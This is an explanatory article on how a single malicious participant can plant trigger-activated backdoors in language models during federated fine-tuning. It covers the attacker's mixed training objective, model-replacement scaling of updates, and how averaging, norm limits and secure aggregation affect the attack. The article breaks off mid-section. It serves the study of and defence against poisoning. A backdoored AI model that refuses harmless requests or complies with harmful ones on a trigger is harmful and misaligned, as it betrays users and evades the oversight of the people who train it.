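# Backdoors planted in large language models by a single malicious participant in federated fine-tuning

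## What is federated fine-tuning, and what is a backdoor?

In federated fine-tuning, several organisations adapt one language model together while each keeps its training data to itself. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machines and shares only the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. A coordinator, usually a server, combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it back. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when a prompt contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves as usual. Because no participant sees what the others train on, a single dishonest participant can train a backdoor into its own copy, and the combining step can then spread it to every participant.

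The federated approach began with mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for photographs and typed text, which are often too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. With language models, the participants are more often institutions. Sherpa.ai's *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) argues that much of the world's most valuable text sits in patient histories and customer communications that their holders cannot share. Sherpa.ai has an interest in that view because it sells federated training, but hospitals and drug companies have acted on it too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) describes the method as a way to reduce privacy risk, since raw data stays at its source. Some risk remains, because an update can still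 expose private data. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update to a simple word-counting model can reveal exactly which words a user typed.

### One round of training

Most federated work on language models is instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests using pairs of instructions and good responses. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a research framework for this kind of training, gives an example in which the instruction asks for the full name of ICML, an AI conference, and the response supplies it. Training adjusts the weights to make each piece of the response more probable, given the instruction and the pieces before it, but doesn't train the model to predict the instruction.

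One round then has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current shared model, θₜ, to the participants in that round.
2. Each participant k runs a set number of training steps on its own examples and arrives at a local model, θₖ.
3. Each participant uploads θₖ or, what comes to the same thing, its update Δₖ = θₖ − θₜ.
4. The coordinator averages the uploads, and the result, θₜ₊₁, is the starting point of the next round.

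The usual averaging rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

θₜ₊₁ = Σₖ pₖ θₖ, where pₖ = nₖ / Σⱼ nⱼ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples that participant k holds, and both sums run over the participants in that round. Because the weights pₖ add up to one, we can also write the rule as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Σₖ pₖ Δₖ, which means the new model is the old one plus a weighted average of the updates. If three hospitals hold 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 examples, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a change that only the smallest hospital makes reaches the shared model at a fifth of its original size.

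A participant's weight in a round can be much larger than its share of all the data, because many systems use only a few participants per round. In Ye and colleagues' general instruction-tuning experiment, 20 participants held 20,000 examples in total, and two were chosen at random for each of 200 rounds of ten local steps. If the datasets are equal in size, a participant has half the weight in the rounds that include it and none in the others.

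Averaging the weights of two neural networks may not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets this condition because all participants start each round from the same weights, θₜ.

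Participants can gain considerably from joining. Ye and colleagues trained models to judge the sentiment of short financial texts. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 79.1% for a model trained with FedAvg across 50 participants, compared with 69.9% for a model trained on one participant's data. They also used the same loop for value alignment, which teaches a model which answers people prefer and which requests to decline. For alignment, each training example contains an instruction with a better and a worse response, and only the local training in step 2 changes.

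### Why participants exchange adapters

A large language model has billions of weights, and sending all of them back and forth every round takes a lot of time and bandwidth. This is one reason federated projects rarely update the full set of weights, according to *Federated Large Language Models*, a survey by Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025). The survey adds that these projects concentrate on fine-tuning because most participants lack the hardware to jointly train a large model from scratch.

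The common remedy is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of big matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each pretrained matrix W₀ as it is and adds a correction built from two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is initially zero and the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one. Training then changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in the full matrix.

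When Hu and colleagues applied rank-4 adapters to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the file saved for each fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several language benchmarks. After training, the owner can add BA to W₀, so that the adapter is no longer separate and the model runs at its original speed.

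Everyone in a federation already holds the same W₀, so only the adapters need to be sent. In one set-up, Ye and colleagues trained and exchanged 4.194 million numbers per round, 0.06% of the 6,738 million in the base model. At two bytes per number, each upload is about 8 megabytes instead of more than 13 gigabytes. A coordinator that applies FedAvg to adapters averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately. The product of these two averages generally differs from the average of the products, so the shared model receives only an approximation of the average change.

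### Other ways of dividing the work

Some distributed training has nothing to do with private data. A company may want to train one model across several data centres, but the connections between them are too slow for conventional training, which synchronises all machines after every step. In geo-distributed training, each site takes many steps between synchronisations. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites DiLoCo, which synchronises once per 500 local steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. The arithmetic closely resembles FedAvg, but a single company normally owns every site, so a malicious participant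 would have to be an insider or an intruder.

Peer-to-peer training has no coordinator. Each node trains locally, sends its adapter to its neighbours in a communication network, and averages its own adapter with those it receives. Every node therefore has a slightly different model, and what one node learns spreads one step further through the network each round. Nobody sees all the updates, which matters for defence against backdoors.

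A third arrangement splits the model itself. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* describes Agora, a system in which each device hosts one stage of the model, a block of consecutive layers, and passes its intermediate results to a device hosting the next stage. Several devices hold copies of each stage in case one drops out. Participants can thus train a model too large for any of their own machines. Devices on different stages exchange intermediate results and error signals. FedAvg does not describe this exchange, although devices on the same stage do average some of their weights. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, most decentralised training still divides the data and gives every participant the whole model.

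### Who trains this way

Real projects differ in how carefully they choose participants. At the strict end, three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have built a prototype language model by averaging weights without exchanging their datasets. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, they signed a joint memorandum on managing data and transferring weights, and the programme's eventual aim is to train on classified material.

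Drug companies have come closer to using federated fine-tuning routinely, but with a different kind of model. Apheris, which runs federated networks, coordinated the fine-tuning of OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* names the five partners as AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda. Each company used 16 graphics processors, sent back updates of about 2 gigabytes, and waited for the others after every ten training steps. A company could join a training cycle only after security approvals and technical checks. Apheris also works with hospitals. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) mentions a network with records and images from more than 50,000 patients, in which hospitals train locally and a German cloud service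 combines the results.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that participants trained from scratch over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Anyone could join without approval. In each round, participants ran 30 training steps locally and submitted a compressed update. A validator scored the updates, chiefly by whether they reduced the model's prediction error on small samples of data. The system averaged the selected updates equally and rescaled them so that no participant could dominate by submitting a very large update. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, there were about 20 participants, each with eight high-end processors. Two earlier projects that Lidin and colleagues use for comparison, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved contributors.

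Pluralis Research has run three open training rounds since September 2025, most recently for a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026. Its paper *Agora* states that a long run will eventually attract peers who join to disrupt it. Covenant and the Pluralis runs are pre-training rather than fine-tuning, however, and OpenFold3 is not a language model. The laboratories' prototype comes closest to institutions pooling what a language model can learn from their private text, and its participants know one another well.

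### Backdoors and triggers

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), a study of peer-to-peer training, gives a harmless example. When a user asks about the advantages of digital technologies in the classroom, an ordinary model mentions student engagement and customised learning. If the nonsense word "BadMagic" appears in the middle of the question, the backdoored model apologises and replies that it lacks the capability to follow the instruction. Without the word, it answers normally. The model links the word to a refusal only because an attacker trained it to do so.

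Triggers can take many forms besides strange words. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists some as small as a missing letter or an exclamation mark in place of a full stop, and others as broad as a sentence structure, a topic or an archaic prose style. Ordinary users will almost never type "BadMagic", so the attacker has to supply it. If the trigger is a common topic, however, users can set off the backdoor without knowing it is there.

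Experiments use four main kinds of target behaviour. A refusal backdoor, as above, makes the model decline harmless requests. Biswas and colleagues compare this to a denial of service on a subject of the attacker's choice, and note that a backdoored model can pass for a cautious one, because well-behaved models also refuse some requests. A negative-sentiment backdoor makes the model's answers hostile or disparaging, for instance whenever a certain company or public figure comes up.

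Misclassification backdoors affect models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. The trigger makes the model output the attacker's label regardless of the text's content. Much of the older research studies this kind of backdoor, and success is easy to count because the output either matches the attacker's label or doesn't. In unsafe compliance, the trigger makes the model carry out harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Counting successes requires judging whether the answer gives harmful help, and different judges will apply different standards. A 90% success rate for misclassification is therefore quite a different finding from the same rate for unsafe compliance, in both difficulty and consequences.

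### How to read an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model produces the attacker's behaviour. Measuring it only on prompts with the trigger can be misleading. For example, two models might both refuse 78% of prompts that contain the trigger, but when the trigger is removed from those prompts, one refuses 2% and the other 75%. Only the first has a meaningful backdoor, because the second refuses most prompts whether or not the trigger is present.

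The same problem arises with the other targets. A model that guesses between two labels will output the attacker's label about half the time. If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals in general, it will comply with harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present, so a high compliance rate on prompts containing the trigger would not show that the backdoor was the cause.

An odd word in the middle of a question might confuse any model into refusing, and clean prompts cannot reveal this effect. A further comparison, with a model trained the same way but without an attacker, helps show how much of the refusal rate is due to the attack. Biswas and colleagues made this comparison in a 16-node network and found a success rate of up to 78% for the worst-affected honest participant, against a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker.

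Evaluations should report performance on clean prompts alongside attack success rates, usually as accuracy on standard benchmarks or as a score for answer quality. An attack that badly degrades this performance is easy to notice, and participants who test each new version of the model against their old one would probably discard the new one. Evaluations of defences should also include clean performance, because a coordinator can bring the attack success rate close to zero by rejecting nearly every update, but this also loses most of the improvement that honest participants joined to get.

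## What can a single malicious participant control, and what can it not?

A threat model lists what an attacker can do, what it knows and what lies outside its reach. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, set one out for image classifiers and phone keyboards, and it carries over to language models with few changes. The malicious participant controls:

- its training data, including both the instructions and the responses;
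- its training procedure, such as the number of steps, the learning rate and the quantity that training minimises;
- its update, which it can alter after training and before sending;
- its conduct over time, since it can change any of these from one round to the next.

It does not control:

- the other participants' data or training;
- the aggregation rule;
- the rounds in which it takes part, if the coordinator samples participants;
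- the prompts that users later type.

The participant also learns a good deal, because it receives the shared model in every round it joins. Suppose the coordinator uses FedAvg and the attacker, participant m, knows its own weight pₘ. The change between two successive shared models is

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = pₘΔₘ + Σₖ≠ₘ pₖΔₖ

The attacker knows the left side and its own term, so it can subtract its term to get the weighted sum of everyone else's updates. With two participants, this gives it the other's exact update. With ten, it gets a sum of nine updates, which shows the general direction of honest training but not who contributed what.

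How much sampling restrains an attacker depends on the size of the federation. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, with 20 participants, two per round and 200 rounds, a given participant would take part about 20 times and have a 1 in 100 chance of being selected in both of any two given consecutive rounds. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, analyse a related arrangement in which the model's owner picks one trainer at random for each step. If the attacker needs t malicious steps, is picked with probability p at each step, and keeps its partial progress through honest steps, it waits t/p steps on average. If every honest step erases that progress, the attacker needs t selections in a row and waits (p⁻ᵗ − 1)/(1 − p) steps on average. For p = 0.1 and t = 3, the average wait is 30 steps in the first case and 1,110 in the second. Seddik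 and colleagues treat these as the attacker's best and worst cases.

They also assume that the attacker does not know when training will end, and so cannot save its effort for the last steps. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a consortium of institutions. Its members would probably agree on a schedule in advance. Federations of up to a hundred institutions also normally include every participant in every round, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). A malicious hospital among ten would therefore contribute to every version of the model.

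### Data poisoning and model poisoning

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary inserts or modifies training examples, and model poisoning as one in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. In a federation, a data poisoner runs the agreed training program on bad examples and sends the resulting update. A model poisoner can also change the program or edit the update.

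Data poisoning is more limited than model poisoning because honest training can produce only certain updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input, which training uses to adjust that input, is 0 or 1 whatever the data. A data poisoner can't make it 50, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, eight model poisoners achieved 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. Data poisoning alone took 400 participants to reach the same accuracy. The word predictor was far smaller than today's language models, so the ratio may not carry over.

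Published studies assume attackers with different powers, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) test a defence for a coordinator that sees every update. *Ghost in the Cloud*, a study of geo-distributed and federated training, considers a coordinator that can also run the uploaded models and examine their answers.

| Study | Malicious participants | What they can change | What the defender can examine |
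|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | One or a small group | Data, training and update | Only the combined update, under secure aggregation |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 4 of 10 | Data, training and update | Every update, but no data |
| Biswas and colleagues | 1 of 16 in the experiment described earlier | Data and training | Adapters from direct neighbours |
| *Ghost in the Cloud* | One | Data and training | Every uploaded model and its answers |
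| Seddik and colleagues | Any number of the trainers | The data in their own steps | A sample of the training steps |

A result with four attackers out of ten doesn't show what one attacker could do. Even a single attacker may violate a defence's assumptions. Biswas and colleagues require a strict majority of honest nodes in every neighbourhood. In a ring, each node has two neighbours, so a single attacker makes up half the neighbourhood of each node next to it, which breaks this requirement. Their attacker also knows the whole communication network and the defence in use. In their main experiments, it discards the adapters it receives, so honest training elsewhere never weakens its copy of the backdoor.

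### What the defender sees

In ordinary fine-tuning, the company that trains the model holds the examples, so it can search them for refusals of harmless questions, look for a word those questions share, delete the examples and retrain. This search may miss a subtle trigger, but it takes little effort and doesn't require knowing how backdoors look inside a network. In federated fine-tuning, each participant keeps its own examples, so only the malicious participant can search the poisoned ones.

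The coordinator receives numbers rather than training data. Chen and colleagues count 16,777,216 of them in an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, and no single number corresponds to a word or a training example. Inspecting a participant's files would not prove what data it used, because a dishonest participant could present one dataset and train on another. To be sure, an auditor would have to repeat the training from the same starting weights with the same data and compare the results. Seddik and colleagues propose to reduce the computation this takes by verifying only about a tenth of the steps, but in their setup all the trainers have access to the data batches. Hospitals that use federated training because they may not share patient records cannot give an auditor the data needed to repeat it.

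Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods, can hide even the individual updates by letting the coordinator learn only their sum. Federations adopt it because an update can expose private data. In one common design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three participants want to change a weight by 2, −1 and 5. They might upload 27, −33 and 12 instead. The uploaded values are very different from the real ones, but both sets add up to 6.

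If the third participant changes its 5 to 500, the sum jumps to 501, and the coordinator cannot tell who caused the jump. A subtler change would not stand out. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a new protocol of this kind, acknowledges that hiding individual updates limits the detection of malicious ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation helps the attacker, since the coordinator can neither spot an unusual update nor trace it to its sender. Secure aggregation would also have prevented the validator in the Covenant-72B project from scoring each submission separately, as it did.

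A coordinator can still judge the combined model. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a method in which participants measure the shared model's error on their own data and report it. The coordinator then adjusts the reputations of those who trained in the previous round and selects participants with high reputations for the next one. This is compatible with secure aggregation and should catch an attack that damages the model's general performance. But a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers intact would barely change the reported errors, because honest participants' data rarely contains the trigger. And if everyone trains in every round, the coordinator can't tell from a bad combined model which participant caused the problem.

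A peer-to-peer node has full access to its neighbours' adapters and can test them, but it has no information about the rest of the network. Biswas and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot determine whether an adapter is unusual for the whole group. Its best reference is its own adapter, which becomes less reliable for comparison once the node has absorbed part of the backdoor.

### Four related threats

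Several malicious participants can combine their weight in the average, and enough of them can outvote the honest participants in defences that rely on a majority. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes collusion within one round from collusion across rounds, where each attacker builds on the work of an earlier one. However, collusion can make attackers easier to detect. Chen and colleagues observe that participants who train the same backdoor send unusually similar updates, and they base their defence on that similarity. A lone attacker has no accomplice sending similar updates, so results for this kind of defence against groups may be a poor guide to how well it works against one participant.

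Honest participants can also spread a backdoor without knowing it. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who can supply poisoned examples, for instance through a crowdsourcing platform, but cannot otherwise influence training. These examples may reach many participants at once, so that rejecting the few strangest updates no longer works. In the proposed defence, each participant screens its own examples and shares summaries with the coordinator to improve everyone's screening. This assumes that all participants are honest, since a malicious one could skip the screening or send false summaries. *ProtegoFed* suggests combining the method with a separate defence against malicious participants.

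*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a malicious coordinator can alter the shared model after aggregation. Honest updates then no longer dilute the change, and the participants need a defence against the coordinator. Secure aggregation does not protect them, because it hides the inputs to the average but does not stop the coordinator from editing the output.

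In systems that split the model between participants, an attacker may hold only some of the layers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who holds layers in the middle of the model and sees neither the prompts nor the answers, but must know the base model and which layers they hold. Defences that compare updates before averaging don't transfer easily to these systems because, as *SENTINEL* (2026) explains, the outputs of different layers cannot be averaged together.

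### Who the participant could be

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, doubt that model poisoning is a realistic threat to federations of banks or hospitals. They argue that contracts bind these participants and professionals maintain their software. An intruder would have to change how an organisation trains its model and keep control for a long time, whereas most large data thefts are brief and don't alter the systems. An organisation that deliberately poisoned the model would risk contractual or criminal liability.

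This is a good argument against a casual intruder, but it is weaker against an insider. An employee who runs the local training job at one hospital already has every capability listed above, without breaking into anything or needing the hospital's approval. An employee who only prepares the data could still poison it. The argument also comes from a study of attacks that lower a small classifier's overall accuracy, which participants are more likely to notice than a backdoor. And an intruder would need access only during training, which may be short for a fine-tuning project.

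The size of the federation also matters. For phone-based federations, Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control at most 0.01% of devices for model poisoning, because buying or breaking into phones and keeping the malicious software up to date costs money. Many of their reassuring results depend on such low shares, whereas one dishonest member in a consortium of ten makes up 10% of the participants.

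Anonymous volunteers are the easiest attackers to imagine in open projects, because they can join without breaking in and lose little if expelled. *SENTINEL* envisages open training in which participants earn money according to their contributions, which would give strangers another reason to join. A volunteer might also register under several names, creating a colluding group that looks like unrelated participants. But organisations that fine-tune on private text usually know their partners, so for them the most plausible single attacker seems to be an insider at a legitimate participant.

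The attack results in these studies come from experiments, not from attacks on working federations. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) presents a "real case" in which ChatGPT adds a malicious link to its answer when a question begins with "Firstly". However, nobody had planted a backdoor in the model; the user had told it to do this earlier in the same conversation. The example shows how text suitable for poisoning could end up in chat logs that a company later trains on. A shortage of reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor doesn't show on ordinary prompts and the other participants never see the data used to plant it.

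## How does one participant's update put a trigger into the shared model?

A malicious participant trains its copy of the model on both ordinary examples and examples that contain the trigger. Averaging the participants' updates shrinks the effect of the triggered examples on the shared model. But the attacker can add to that effect in every round, and the other participants' training may do little to undo it.

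### What the attacker's training changes

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability. In its simplest form, the loss on an instruction x with the desired response y is

ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. If a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a question with a particular refusal, the loss for that refusal is 6.9. If the chance is 90%, the loss is 0.1.

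Honest participants lower this loss on their own examples. The attacker has a further goal, and Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, a study of backdoors in federated image classifiers, write its objective as the loss on clean examples plus the loss on triggered ones. For a language model, that is

L = L_clean + L_trigger, where L_clean = Σ ℓ(x, y) and L_trigger = Σ ℓ(x ⊕ τ, y*)

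Here x ⊕ τ is an instruction with the trigger τ inserted, and y* is the response the attacker wants, such as a refusal. In their language-model experiments, Chen and colleagues give the malicious participants the same kind of mixed objective.

The attacker needs both terms. With L_trigger alone, the model could lower its loss by refusing every question, which users would soon notice. L_clean penalizes refusing ordinary questions, so the total loss is lowest when the model refuses if the trigger is present and answers normally if it is absent. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a small pattern of pixels as a trigger, training on too few ordinary images caused the attacker's model to give the attacker's label to most images, including those without the pattern.

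The two terms also let us split the attacker's update. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, records how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights a short distance the other way. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, one step by the attacker, participant m, gives

Δₘ = −η∇L_clean − η∇L_trigger = uₘ + v

where η is the step size, uₘ is the task part and v is the backdoor part. This is exact for one step. Over many steps it is only an approximation, because each step changes the weights at which the next gradients apply. In their study of signal aggregation, Zhao and colleagues therefore write such an update as a weighted sum of a task part and a backdoor part, plus noise.

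A coordinator receives only the total, and it cannot calculate v without knowing the trigger and the attacker's response. Zhao and colleagues knew which participants held poisoned data, so they could estimate the backdoor direction by subtracting the average update of the clean participants from the average update of those with poisoned data.

### How averaging dilutes the backdoor

Suppose n participants have equal weight and only participant m is malicious. FedAvg then gives

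θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (1/n) Σₖ uₖ + (1/n) v

Averaging keeps the task parts of everyone's updates at full size where they agree, but it shrinks the backdoor part, v, to 1/n of its size because only one of the n participants contributes it. If ten participants all raise one weight by 0.3 while learning the task, the shared weight also rises by 0.3. If the attacker raises a different weight by 0.3 for the backdoor and nobody else changes it, that shared weight rises by only 0.03.

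When the coordinator samples participants, n is the number sampled in that round. If it weights their updates by dataset size, the attacker's weight pₘ replaces 1/n, and an attacker could gain influence by overstating how much data it has. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, averages all updates equally for this reason.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest how much dilution can matter. Ten participants fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models and followed the training procedure honestly, but some held examples that an outsider had poisoned. With one affected participant, the attack success rate stayed below 1%. When all ten held poisoned examples, the rate rose above 70%, even with a smaller proportion of poisoned examples. Averaging ten updates with similar backdoor parts keeps that part about the same size instead of diluting it. However, the total amount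 of poisoned data may have differed between the two cases, so dilution may not explain the whole gap.

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a participant who only trained on backdoored examples for one round failed to introduce the backdoor. They concluded that this approach was very slow and required the coordinator to select the attacker often. A consortium that includes every participant in every round meets that requirement by default.

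### Why small contributions can add up

Averaging dilutes each new update, but not necessarily what the shared model has already learned. Every participant starts the next round from θₜ₊₁, which contains the small change (1/n)v. If the honest participants' training doesn't alter this change, their uploaded models still contain it, and averaging preserves it in full. The attacker trains from a model already shifted slightly towards the backdoor, and adds another 1/n of whatever it changes.

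How much honest training interferes with the backdoor depends on how often honest participants' data contains the trigger. Each honest participant computes gradients from its own examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger word "BadMagic", the model's response to that word doesn't affect the loss, so honest training doesn't directly correct it.

The word predictor in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments kept the weights for different words unusually separate. About 94% of its weights were word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one word, and a participant changed only the embeddings of words in its own data. Other participants' updates could therefore leave the weights associated with a rare trigger sentence almost untouched. The weights in a large language model are less separate. An adapter on the attention matrices affects how the model processes every word,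 so training on unrelated text can accidentally disturb a backdoor.

Honest participants' training can counteract a backdoor whose trigger is common in their data. If the trigger is the name of a well-known company, they may hold many examples that mention it and give normal answers, and training on these examples lowers the probability of the attacker's response. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that some backdoors weakened faster than others, and suggested that honest updates overwrite a backdoor more readily when its trigger resembles honest data. An attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor by accident needs a common trigger, so honest updates will counteract that backdoor more strongly.

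### A toy model of the build-up

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how these effects interact. Let b be the strength of the backdoor in the shared model, from 0 for none to 1 for the full strength that the attacker wants. In each round:

- the attacker's training closes a share g of the remaining gap, so its local model ends at b + g(1 − b);
- each honest participant's training removes a share λ of the existing backdoor, so its local model ends at b − λb.

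Averaging one malicious model with n − 1 honest ones changes b by

(1/n)g(1 − b) − ((n − 1)/n)λb

The factor 1 − b makes the attacker's push weaken as the backdoor nears completion. The honest pull is proportional to b, because honest training can only remove what is there. Setting the change to zero gives the level at which the two balance:

b* = g / (g + (n − 1)λ)

With ten participants, g = 0.5 and no backdoor at the start, the model gives these values:

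| Honest pull λ | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If honest training never affects the backdoor, adding participants only delays it. With 100 participants instead of ten, b would take about 205 rounds to reach 0.64 instead of 20, but it would still approach 1. Even a small honest pull lowers the final level, and the effect grows with the federation because n − 1 participants apply the pull at once. With λ = 0.02, the final level is 0.74 with ten participants and 0.20 with 100. A large federation is therefore much better protected against a trigger that its members' data at least occasionally counteracts than against one that the data never counteracts.

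The backdoor's strength b can rise a lot with little effect on the attack success rate, as long as a normal answer remains far more probable than a refusal. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the log-odds of a refusal on triggered prompts (the logarithm of the chance of refusal divided by the chance of no refusal) rise evenly from −6 to +6 as b goes from 0 to 1. The refusal rate then starts at about 0.2%. With λ = 0, it reaches 4% after five rounds, 23% after ten and 85% after 20. With λ = 0.2, it never passes about 3%. A backdoor that settles at b = 0.22 would barely show up in tests, while one that settles at 0.74 would produce refusals 94% of the time.

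Biswas and colleagues saw a similar delay in their peer-to-peer experiments with one attacker among 16 nodes. For about ten rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused triggered prompts no more often than if they had rejected every malicious adapter. Their average refusal rate then rose above 50%, so a low success rate early in training is poor evidence that an attack has failed.

Dilution works somewhat differently in that network because the nodes share no common model. Each node had three neighbours and averaged four adapters, including its own, so the attacker's adapter had a weight of 1/4 in each neighbour's model, although the attacker was one of 16 nodes. Averaging in an honest neighbour's cleaner adapter also weakens a node's backdoor, even if that neighbour's training never involves the trigger. If the attacker stayed at b = 1 and a node's other two neighbours stayed at 0, that node's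 b would settle at 1/3. But those neighbours also absorb some of the backdoor. If no training removes it and the attacker ignores everyone else's adapters, every node in a connected network moves towards the attacker's value.

Zhao and colleagues measured the build-up by comparing, in each round, the squared size of the shared update along the estimated backdoor direction with the squared size of the rest. This ratio rose quickly to a peak, then declined for a long time, and the peak came later when fewer participants held poisoned data. They attribute the decline to the attack's success, because once the model gives the attacker's response to triggered prompts, the loss on those prompts is close to zero, and so is its gradient. In the toy model, the factor 1 − b has the same effect. A shrinking backdoor signal in the updates can therefore mean that the shared model has already learned the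 backdoor.

The toy model treats g and λ as constants, although both depend on the learning rate, the data and the stage of training, and it represents millions of weights as a single number. It can explain why an attacker might fail in one experiment and succeed in another, but it cannot predict the success rate in a real federation.

### Cancelling the average in a single round

A model poisoner can enlarge its update so that averaging shrinks it back to the intended size, instead of waiting for small contributions to accumulate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack, called model replacement, in 2018.

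Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to receive, and Δ̃ the update it sends. With equal weights, the next shared model equals X if

θₜ + (1/n)(Δ̃ + Σₖ≠ₘ Δₖ) = X

Solving for the attacker's update gives

Δ̃ = n(X − θₜ) − Σₖ≠ₘ Δₖ

The attacker generally doesn't know the sum on the right when it sends its update. Late in training, however, the shared model improves only slowly, and the differences between honest updates tend to cancel out. The sum is then small, which leaves

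Δ̃ ≈ n(X − θₜ)

The factor n cancels the 1/n in the average. If the honest updates don't cancel each other out, the shared model becomes X plus their usual contribution to the average, so it may keep the backdoor and still gain something from the honest training. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' setup, the coordinator also multiplied the combined update by a constant, and the attacker had to adjust how much it enlarged its update to match. Enlarging the update less replaced only part of the shared model but could still achieve good accuracy on the backdoor task.

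In a test on an image classifier trained by 100 participants, ten per round, a single malicious update raised the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting its accuracy on ordinary images. One participant could therefore be enough to plant a backdoor, at least when the coordinator accepts updates of any size. The classifier had only 2.7 million weights and the attacker's target was a single label, so the result is weak evidence of how easily an enlarged update could change a language model's written answers.

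A limit on update size limits how much influence an attacker can gain by enlarging its update. Suppose ten participants each compute an update of length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and one of them, the attacker, enlarges its update to length 10. Without a limit, averaging divides the attacker's update by ten and leaves a change of length 1, which is the full backdoor. If the coordinator scales every longer update down to length 1, the attacker's change has length 0.1 after averaging, the same as if it had never been enlarged. With a limit of S and n participants, the attacker can enlarge its change by a factor of at most S divided by the change's length, and it contributes at most S/n to the average. Enlarging the update beyond the limit gains the attacker nothing, a point that Fenaux and colleagues make about any rule that bounds the influence of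 a single update.

The limit restores the dilution but doesn't remove the backdoor part of the update, so the attacker can still build up a backdoor over many rounds. Fenaux and colleagues describe an image classifier in which one malicious participant out of 20 implanted a backdoor without adapting its attack to any defence. They class the backdoor as weakly inserted, meaning that the attacker's updates stayed fairly close to the honest ones. In Chen and colleagues' work, the malicious participants also enlarge their updates only slightly and attack from the start of training. The coordinator's choice of limit therefore mainly affects how quickly a persistent attacker makes progress.

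### What changes when participants average adapters

The calculations so far assume that the coordinator averages the shared weights directly. With LoRA, the model's behaviour depends on the product BA, but the coordinator averages B and A separately, and the product of those averages only approximates the average weight change.

Leaving out LoRA's constant scaling factor, the product of the two averages is

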